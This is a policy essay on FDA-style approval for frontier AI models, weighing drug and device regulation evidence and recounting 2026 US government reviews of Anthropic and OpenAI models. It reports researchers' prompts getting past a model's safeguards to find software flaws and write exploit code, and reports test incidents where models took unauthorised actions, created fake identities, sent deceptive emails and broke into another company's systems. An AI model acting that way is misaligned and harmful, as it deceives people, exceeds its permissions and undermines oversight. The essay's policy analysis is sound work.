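Doctors can identify the victims of a dangerous drug, and reporters can find the official who approved it. Deaths caused by delaying a good drug are harder to trace, because patients die of the disease they already had and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (Thierer and Chilson, 2026) calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". Its main example is propranolol, a type of heart drug called a beta blocker, which the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The paper cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year.

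Officials who expect blame for approving a harmful drug, but not for delaying a useful one, have a reason to ask for another trial. Ross Marchand, who runs a taxpayers' campaign group, makes this argument against approval for AI in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as a decade earlier, although companies are now testing many more. This is weak evidence that officials are too cautious, because the additional drugs may not have worked.

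An AI regulator might face more pressure to approve than to refuse. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental AIDS treatments. They could organise because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. An AI developer's customers would also know which model they were waiting for, and the developer could afford lobbyists. The future victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus cannot organise, because nobody knows who they will be. The least visible losses from delay would be the products and discoveries that other people would have made with the model.

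### Fewer drugs after 1962

The best-known estimate of what drug approval costs is in the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He studied the 1962 amendments, which made companies prove that their drugs worked. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical ingredient a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Something other than the law might have caused that fall. To test this, Peltzman built a statistical model of drug introductions before the amendments, based mainly on the size of the prescription market. The model predicted that companies would have kept introducing about 41 drugs a year without the new law, so he attributed the whole difference to the law.

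Losing those drugs mattered only if they worked. Peltzman reasoned that doctors who had believed exaggerated claims about a drug would prescribe it less once they had used it. Demand for new drugs hardly fell in their first four years, so he concluded that few of them were useless. He estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year from the missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition, but saved perhaps $100 million by not buying drugs that did not work. The net loss was like a tax of 5–10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on medicines each year.

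Peltzman's estimate of the savings looks too low. He counted only drugs with new ingredients, leaving out the roughly 300 new combinations and copies of existing drugs that companies had been introducing each year. Medical experts were especially critical of combinations. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's review of older medicines, which found nearly a third of them ineffective. His own data also weakly suggest that the law worked. The American Medical Association had doubts about 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62, either because they might not work or because something cheaper or better existed, but about only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman thought the difference might be due to chance.

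Other critics suggested that scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, describe a test of this idea that compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Harder discoveries should have affected both countries. The research cost per new drug did rise in both, but it rose more in the United States, and they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the American cost. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but too confident in blaming it for the entire decline.

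His method also assumes that buyers would have had decent evidence without the law. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that in an unregulated market cheap, poor trials would drive out expensive, good ones. Poor AI evaluations could likewise drive out good ones if customers can't tell a careful test from a flattering one.

Peltzman measured the cost of requiring proof that a drug worked. Companies had already been filing evidence of safety since 1938. Grabowski and Vernon report that the industry was introducing a record number of new drugs in the late 1950s, when the FDA's safety reviews took seven months on average. Most proposals for frontier AI would require only proof of safety. Customers can find out whether a model is useful by trying it, much as Peltzman thought doctors did with drugs, but they can't find out that way whether it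 could help a stranger make a weapon. His results are therefore a better argument against requiring AI developers to prove usefulness than against safety reviews.

### What does it cost to develop a drug?

A Cato Institute article from 1985 put the cost of developing a new drug at $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* gives $2.56 billion for the 2000s and early 2010s, in 2013 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 25 times the 1976 figure. The later estimate includes money spent on drugs that failed and the returns investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

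Regulation accounts for only part of this. Companies now work on harder diseases, and they would run some trials even if no law required them. The figures are also a poor guide to what AI approval would cost. A drug trial is slow because researchers must recruit patients and wait for results, whereas a developer can run thousands of tests on a model in a day. Thierer and Chilson contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that a model may last. Most of those years are spent on discovery and trials. The FDA's review takes only 6 to 10 months, though even that would be far too long for a frontier model.

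### Faster review and longer trials

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimated that the FDA's system of fees and deadlines gave companies and consumers a combined benefit of $18 billion to $31 billion by speeding up access to new drugs. *Peltzman Revisited* found "unprecedented net benefits" from accelerated vaccine approval in 2020, when a delay of a few months would have caused many deaths.

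Deadlines may also lead to mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study in which Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan Zucker compared approval times for every new type of drug that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, an AI law that set a deadline without paying for enough reviewers would lead to hurried decisions.

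Heart stents, small mesh tubes that hold open blocked arteries, offer a better test of whether approval is worth the wait, because the same products faced different rules in the United States and Europe. The FDA required proof that stents worked, usually from large randomised trials, while the private bodies that certified devices in Europe checked only their safety. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, collected monthly prices and sales from hospitals in both regions for 2004 to 2013.

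European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But researchers had published a clinical trial for 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved.

A stent's European sales became steadier and rose over time while it was in an American trial. Sales of stents that were not in American trials did neither, although doctors were using them every day. Grennan and Town concluded that doctors learned from the trials but learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody was systematically recording how patients fared.

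They then estimated how much testing would give patients, hospitals and manufacturers the greatest total benefit. American requirements were about right. In Europe, trials at least six months longer would have raised the total benefit by 5–8%, even after subtracting the losses from delay. The EU tightened its rules in 2017. In the extreme case where monitoring after sale taught doctors as much as trials did, at no extra cost, the total benefit would have grown by 19%.

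This is the best evidence that compulsory testing can be worth the delay, though it covers only one device, bought by specialists who follow the research. It also undermines the case for releasing a model and finding its faults through use. AI developers could learn more from use than stent makers did, because they can record what their models do, but only if somebody searches those records for harm.

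### When the FDA relaxed its rules

*Regulating the Innovators* (Parker Rogers, 2025) examines what happened after the FDA moved some types of medical device into a lower risk class, comparing them with similar devices whose rules stayed the same.

Twelve types of medical device moved from Class III, which requires full approval, to Class II. New patents and products rose by between 140% and 315%. The rate at which new firms entered each market rose by 600%, from only one every ten years. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries and deaths, but his preferred comparison gave weak evidence of more hospitalisations. Matthew Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* called the injury results in an earlier draft "somewhat noisy". With so few device types, Rogers could easily have missed a real increase in harm.

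When simpler devices moved from Class II to Class I, where most need no review, the price of procedures that used them fell. The estimated fall was 32% when an AI model matched the devices to the procedures and 14% when human experts did. Hospitalisations fell by more than 60%. Rogers thinks the main reason was liability. Class II manufacturers could defend themselves in court by showing that they had followed the FDA's rules, and they lost that defence when the rules no longer applied. Large companies, which had the most to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones. Safety did not change after the FDA's 2015 deregulation of another group of devices, whose makers had no such defence left to lose.

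These were established products, and the FDA had chosen many of them because they had caused few injuries. Rogers estimates that, to avoid reducing safety, a device type should be on the market for about 30 years before moving from Class III to Class II, and for about 63 years before moving to Class I. No frontier model has been on the market for nearly that long. His results support letting officials relax the rules for a type of model once they understand its dangers, but they give no reason to start a new technology under light rules.

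Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first firm to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the firms that followed. She estimated that such a delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approval took much less time once the FDA had published clear guidelines on what it wanted to see.

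Frontier developers would often be first, since each new generation of models can do things that earlier ones could not. An AI regulator could spare them much of this delay by publishing its tests and pass marks before applications arrive. It would have to revise both often, and for some dangers, such as hidden misalignment, good tests don't yet exist.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a review delays a frontier model by 30 days and each day of delay costs the public $100 million. This daily cost is the value of having the new model instead of the best one already on sale, which is not the same as the developer's lost revenue. The delay would cost the public $3 billion.

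Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model has a grave defect, and a 50% chance that the review would find the defect and prevent the harm. The review then has a 0.5% chance of preventing a disaster. It is worth its cost only if

0.01 × 0.5 × harm > $3 billion,

which means that the harm must exceed $600 billion. American agencies often value preventing one death at about $13 million, so this is equivalent to around 46,000 deaths.

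The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | Cost of review | Harm above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | $600 billion |
| Review takes 7 days | $700 million | $140 billion |
| Review takes 300 days | $30 billion | $6 trillion |
| Each day costs $10 million | $300 million | $60 billion |
| 10% chance of a grave defect | $3 billion | $60 billion |
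| Review catches 90% of defects | $3 billion | $333 billion |
| Review catches 10% of defects | $3 billion | $3 trillion |

The example so far leaves out the chance that officials wrongly hold back a sound model. If they did this to one sound model in ten, for another 60 days, the expected cost would rise by about $600 million, and the harm would have to exceed roughly $720 billion for approval to be worth its cost.

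A review on these terms would be a poor way to prevent ordinary accidents, even expensive ones, but it could be worthwhile against the worst disasters. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. For a model that might cause harm on that scale, a 30-day review would pay for itself if the chance of a grave defect were above about 1 in 2,700. Nobody can measure such a small probability for a frontier model, so people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether to require approval.

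Suppose a rival is likely to release a model with the same dangerous capability anyway. If that model has a 50% chance of causing the same disaster, the review prevents only half as much expected harm, and the disaster must cause more than $1.2 trillion in damage for the review to be worth its cost. At 90%, the damage must exceed $6 trillion, and at 100%, the review prevents no harm.

But the rival's model would also give the public many of the delayed benefits. If it replaced 90% of both the benefits and the harm, the delay would cost the public only $300 million, and the answer would return to $600 billion. The delayed developer would still lose sales to its rival, so the rival matters more to the developer than to the public. The argument also depends on both models being equally dangerous. A rival with better safeguards might offer the same capability with less risk, and a law that covered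 both companies could delay both.

The example leaves out some benefits of approval. Developers who know that a regulator will examine a model may find and fix defects before applying, and hospitals or banks may adopt an approved model more readily. The example also leaves out the developer's spending on tests, though this would probably be small compared with $3 billion.

### Who would pay?

Running the regulator would cost far less than the delays. Peltzman estimated that the 1962 amendments added $7 million to $15 million a year to the FDA's budget, a small fraction of the losses he attributed to them. In the worked example, two days of delay cost more than the £140 million that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority took in in one year. A government that wanted approval for frontier models should hire plenty of reviewers, because saving even a few days on each model could cover their cost.

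Developers would pay for the tests and probably for much of the regulator. They could accept lower profits or charge customers more, as Seidman says of drug companies. Customers would also wait longer for new models. Without approval, more of the risk falls on people who may never have used the model, which is a reason to charge developers rather than taxpayers, even though approval benefits the public as a whole.

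### Would a licence protect the largest companies?

Thierer and Chilson argue that big firms can hire lawyers and survive delays, while start-ups and university laboratories cannot. The history of drug regulation supports their argument. Grabowski and Vernon counted 51 companies that introduced a new drug between 1957 and 1961, but only 23 between 1967 and 1971. The four largest firms' share of all drug sales stayed at about a quarter, but their share of sales of new drugs doubled to 49%.

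Lighter rules had the opposite effect on device makers. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, the firms with the least FDA experience submitted about 850% more new products, and those with the most submitted about 50% more. A survey that Rogers cites put the average cost of full device approval at $75 million, which would ruin many start-ups but barely affect a company with billions in revenue.

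Neel Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, warned in a 2023 paper that a licensing system could entrench established AI companies and that the government might lack the expertise to run one. Carpenter and Ezell list the paper among critiques of licensing.

The best answer is to exempt small firms altogether. State laws on frontier AI already exempt them from the heaviest duties. *Certified Safe* expects few models to need approval anyway, because dangerous capabilities require large investments. A start-up below the threshold would then file no application and pay no fee. Legislators could also phase in fees for companies that have just crossed the threshold, as the FDA does in a small way by waiving the fee for a small company's first drug application.

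An exemption does not fully solve the problem. A company close to the threshold might stop growing to avoid the rules, and a start-up that builds on a larger developer's model would still have to wait for that model to be approved. If small firms become able to build dangerous models, the exemption will also become riskier, and legislators will have to choose between more competition and more protection.

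### Open-weight models

Approval could be hardest on developers who publish their weights. Many earn little or nothing from each copy, so they would struggle to pay for a long application. They also cannot promise to watch for misuse or withdraw a model later. If a regulator made those promises a condition of approval, it would in effect ban open weights. Researchers and small companies would lose models they can study and adapt without permission.

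A compute threshold would exempt most of these developers, since most open-weight models are far smaller than frontier models. For the largest ones, a regulator could consider how much danger the model adds beyond that of models people can already download, instead of requiring the same controls as for a closed model. It could also let a developer offer the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, so people could look for serious faults while the developer could still correct them.

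There is nevertheless a good case for a stricter decision before the release of an open-weight model near the frontier. In the worked example, a regulator that approved a closed model by mistake could still prevent some of the harm by ordering it off the market. It could not do that with a model that thousands of people had already copied. An open-weight developer would therefore have to meet a heavier burden of proof for the most dangerous capabilities, and no exemption or discount on fees would remove that burden.

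### A captured regulator or a political one

Industries sometimes gain so much influence over their regulator that it serves them instead of the public, which political scientists call capture. The AI Now Institute warns that an FDA for AI could lead to capture and to "check-box certification", in which companies meet formal requirements that do little for safety. An AI regulator might be more vulnerable to capture than the FDA because there are few frontier developers and they employ many of the people who understand the technology.

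The institute worries that a regulator would be too friendly to companies, whereas Marchand worries that it would be too frightened to approve anything. One agency could have both faults, treating familiar companies gently and unfamiliar ones with suspicion. Besides denying companies a say in the agency's budget, legislators could make it publish its reasons for each decision and bar senior staff from joining a developer for some years after they leave. These measures would make favouritism easier to detect, but the employment ban would also make it harder to recruit experts.

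Politicians may also want to use the regulator. A president who could delay a company's most valuable product could demand favours or punish the company for criticising the government. The export controls that briefly cut off access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how fast officials can act against a single firm, and an approval law would give them a permanent opportunity to do so.

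Automatic approval after a deadline, as under the 1938 drug law, would limit political delay, but it would also let a dangerous model through whenever the agency was slow or short of staff. A better rule would require an agency that missed the deadline to show a judge why it needed more time. Developers could also appeal refusals, and the law could limit officials to considering a published list of dangers.

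None of this would stop an administration willing to ignore the law, but a company could more easily challenge a refusal that had to cite a published test result than one based on a general claim about national security.

### Competition with China

American developers could lose ground if they had to wait for approval and Chinese developers did not. A 30-day review of each new model could use up a sixth of a six-month lead.

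How much approval would threaten the American lead would depend on what the law restricted. If it controlled only public release, American developers could keep training and using their models while they waited, and the government could give the military or defenders of critical software early access. The delay would then affect sales more than research. A law that also required approval before training or internal use would catch dangers earlier but put more of the lead at risk. Approval might also help preserve the lead if it required developers to protect their model weights, since a rival that steals a model saves years of work.

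Foreign companies would need the same approval to sell in the United States, as they do for medicines. But the law could not stop them from selling elsewhere, and American companies might launch abroad first. Drug companies did this after 1962. Grabowski and Vernon studied drugs discovered in American laboratories and sold in Britain. In 1960–62, about two-thirds of these had gone on sale in the United States first. By 1972–74, about two-thirds had gone on sale in Britain first or had not reached the United States at all.

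Over the longer term, Europe and many other places moved towards the American standard for drugs, and Carpenter and Ezell count dozens of national and regional regulators that now work similarly. Companies that had already run trials for one large market could use the results in others, which made strict rules easier for other countries to adopt.

But drug rules took decades to converge, and few governments saw medicines as a source of military power. China might copy American tests for biological danger, since an engineered epidemic would threaten it too, and still refuse to delay models that gave it an advantage. The United States could reduce the strategic disadvantage of requiring approval by starting with dangers both countries have reason to fear, and by seeking agreement on common tests while its own reviews were still short.

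### Does approval restrict speech?

Models produce text, and people use them to write, learn and argue. Thierer and Chilson say that requiring approval before such a tool is released sounds like a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech, but they have not settled how far the Constitution protects a model or its output.

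A law would be most open to challenge if it let officials refuse a model because it might spread misinformation or express offensive opinions. It would be easier to defend if it covered only what the model could do, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding someone through producing a virus. This distinction is imperfect, because a model guides people by giving them information, and officials who disliked the political content of its answers could refuse it on the pretext of safety.

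In 1965, when states still had boards that approved films, the Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* that a board could require films to be submitted in advance only if it decided quickly, went to court to justify any ban and carried the burden of proof there. The court reviewing the ban also had to rule promptly. A similar procedure for AI would answer part of the objection about speech as well as the one about political delay. But it would conflict with the central feature of drug approval, which is that the company has to prove its product is safe. If the courts treated frontier models like films, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, which it often could not do with today's tests.

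## What happened when the US government began reviewing models before release?

The United States has never had a licensing law for frontier models. But over about two months in the summer of 2026, its government forced one developer's newest models off the market, persuaded another to delay a launch, and agreed on a review process for later models, all without a new law.

### From Mythos to a cancelled ceremony

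In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government had little formal role then. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models before release if developers agreed. According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, CAISI had nominally completed 40 such evaluations and announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. CAISI deleted the details from its website within days.

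On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an executive order. He wanted models that might create vulnerabilities to be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

Others close to the president disagreed. David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of restraining American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted an order. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters also wanted one, and asked for mandatory testing.

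The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already on planes. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), raised the industry's fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Trump said he did not want to do anything that might reduce America's lead over China.

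The leaked draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for 90 days before release. It also ruled out mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein, both legal scholars, thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They conceded that 90 days was a real burden, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. But they warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when an AI cyber threat arrived, and would probably overreach.

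### What the June order created

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It shortened the window from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Much of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own cyber defences. It also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate fixes for software flaws.

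The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review process for models. They had to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and decide how much ability would make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, would decide which models qualified. Developers could ask whether a model they were developing qualified. If it did, they could let the government examine it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get early access.

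According to the Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), the government would get up to a month to review a model before its public release. The order itself, however, puts those 30 days before release to trusted partners and sets no limit on how long the public might wait after that. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological virus would not qualify a model for review. The order does not specify what should happen if officials find a model too dangerous.

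Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use this part of the order to create a licence, but another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Under a third clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue if a review took longer than 30 days.

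### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their 5.2 successors, they were one model with two levels of safeguards, Fable for general use and Mythos for selected partners. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch.

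At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to block all foreigners from using both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

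The Commerce Department has not published the letter. Its most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often done this for shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never as broadly as in this letter.

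The concern turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Their prompts had got around Fable's safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable than Fable found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

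Anthropic therefore considered the bypass minor. It had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company had an obvious interest in judging the bypass minor, and the government has not published its own analysis. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

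Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

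### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, openly. On 26 June it instead released a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements.

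A week later, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models early. A White House official replied that the White House did not provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. Both accounts could be narrowly true, since no law stopped OpenAI from launching, but it waited until the government was satisfied.

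### A rulebook that only some companies have read

The administration presented its review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, and officials said they did not plan to publish it. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks, which Nolan (2026) collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

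The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the meeting said it doesn't clearly define either term. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days, and officials want it to be as close to ready for launch as possible. Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees can make only limited use of it. This would partly address the dangers of internal deployment, but only for the month just before launch, and staff might already have been using the model for much longer than that.

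Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. That could help their developers, who would not have to wait for a review, or hurt them if customers came to prefer models the government had reviewed. It also means officials would not review the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

On 9 September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts might have to stay secret, but argues that sharing rules only with the largest companies could entrench them and help them capture the regulator. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still secret in mid-October, and it was unclear whether participating developers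 could still share models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, depends on such sharing.

### September's "morally binding" accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to keep the models from hacking into systems. Each would hire an independent auditor to check whether its controls worked, and a committee of its board would consider the auditor's findings.

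Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

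The accord relies on companies and the auditors they hire, whereas the government had acted against a specific model in June and arranged to inspect others itself in August. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who had strongly criticised the government's earlier actions, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step but said it left questions open (Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

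### Was it a licence in practice?

The administration says developers take part by choice. Its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), repeats that the order creates no licence and adds that the administration is not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the programme "voluntary" in name only. It argues that the steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did, because the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. It worries most that a president could abuse secret rules, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or by holding back a model that competed with a company in which his family had invested. It presents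 both examples as hypothetical.

Londoño had reached a similar conclusion in July, although he opposes FDA-style approval for AI. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) called the American arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than the FDA. He argued that officials under a formal regime would have to publish reasons that companies and scientists could challenge, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

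Both critics say that the June controls contradicted the order Trump had signed ten days earlier, or at least made its promise worthless. The order did not change existing export powers, so the contradiction was political rather than legal. Londoño also infers that companies that skip the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Fable is a poor example of this, because Anthropic says the government had tested its safeguards before the launch, which means that taking part did not protect the company.

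The export controls were a licensing requirement in the strict sense, because for 18 days Anthropic could not lawfully give a foreigner access to Fable without the Commerce Department's consent. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because OpenAI agreed to a request. It agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so it may have feared the same treatment, but it may also have shared the government's concern or wanted to keep a large customer happy. The clearest test of whether review is voluntary would be for a developer to refuse it, release its model anyway and see what the government did.

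### The case for intervening

There were good reasons to act quickly in June. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. Fable was the same model behind a set of safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to hundreds of millions of people. The company also says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

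An official who learned of a bypass three days after the launch could not have known at once whether it was minor or unlocked everything Mythos could do. If it was serious, each day of access might have given criminals tools they could keep, whereas Anthropic could reverse an unnecessary pause by switching Fable back on. This favours a short pause, even on weak evidence, but does not explain why the pause lasted 18 days. The obvious first step was to check whether older models could do the same thing, which should not have taken long.

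Export controls were also an odd way to protect the public. The order did so only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality and therefore could not comply with it as written. If Anthropic had been able to check, the order would have cut off foreign hospitals and the company's own foreign engineers but left American criminals with access to Fable.

The case for reviewing later models became stronger over the summer. In July, Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests by the British institute, 17 of them by Mythos. These included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. In early August, Meta became the third large developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. None of these incidents involved a public release, so they support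 stricter rules for testing more directly than they support a wait before launch.

The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the lack of rules. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for American intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models.

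### How it compares with drug approval

Hassett had promised something like the FDA. The table compares drug approval with the three forms of control that followed.

| | Drug approval | June order and August framework | Controls on Fable and Mythos | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | A federal drug law, with a power to refuse | No statute giving a power to refuse | Probably the 2018 export law | None cited |
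| Published standard | Yes, in the law and FDA guidance | No; classified tests and secret rules | No | No |
| Written reasons | A letter to the company; published reviews of approved drugs | None required | A letter without specific details, according to Anthropic | None published |
| Deadline | Target of 6 to 10 months | Up to 30 days, unenforceable | None; lasted 18 days | None; lasted 12 days |
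| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal court | No rights under the order | Private negotiation | None, but OpenAI could refuse |
| Equal treatment | One legal test for all new drugs | Closed models only, reportedly | One company | One company |

The government was much faster than the FDA, but its process lacked almost everything else that makes the FDA's power tolerable to the companies under it. The most serious gap was the lack of an appeals process. The 2018 law exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court, so Anthropic would have had little to rely on except constitutional claims.

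The lack of a published standard did the most practical damage. Nobody outside the government knows how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, so other developers cannot tell whether their own models would fail. Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added capability. Officials could adopt such a scale and announce the score at which they would act, though they should not let developers alone set it.

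Claims of unequal treatment are harder to judge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. But Anthropic's Fable was already on sale and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not, which could explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. Without the government's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the difference was due to hostility towards Anthropic or to timing.

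Görgen also objects to the choice of reviewer. The FDA is a civilian agency that works largely in public, while the NSA keeps secrets by default. He only touches on the NSA's conflict of interest. The FDA has no use for the drugs it reviews, but the NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it would find a model like Mythos extremely useful and might want to keep some of the flaws it discovered secret.

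Drug law has a power that resembles the June controls. If the health secretary finds that a drug is an imminent hazard to public health, the secretary can suspend its approval immediately, but must promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. The government used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. A similar rule for AI would have let officials stop Fable on the evening of 12 June and made them defend the decision soon afterwards.

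### Lessons for a formal licence

Congress cannot prevent government intervention just by declining to pass a licensing law. An administration that had promised not to license models restricted two of them within ten days. The drawbacks of formal licensing should therefore be weighed against those of improvised control, which frightened companies and left them without guidance on what to do.

The Fable case also suggests that approval before release would not be enough. A bypass emerged within three days of launch despite thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the government. A regulator that had approved the model on 9 June would have faced the same decision on 12 June, so a licensing law would need a recall power and a procedure for using it.

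The reviews' speed is weaker evidence. They took 12 and 18 days, well below the 30 that the June order allows, but neither appears to have been a full safety review. In Anthropic's case, officials were dealing with one known bypass. The public does not know what officials checked in GPT-5.6, what they found or whether the delay prevented any harm. Reviews that also covered biological weapons and loss of control, where the tests are less mature, would probably take longer.

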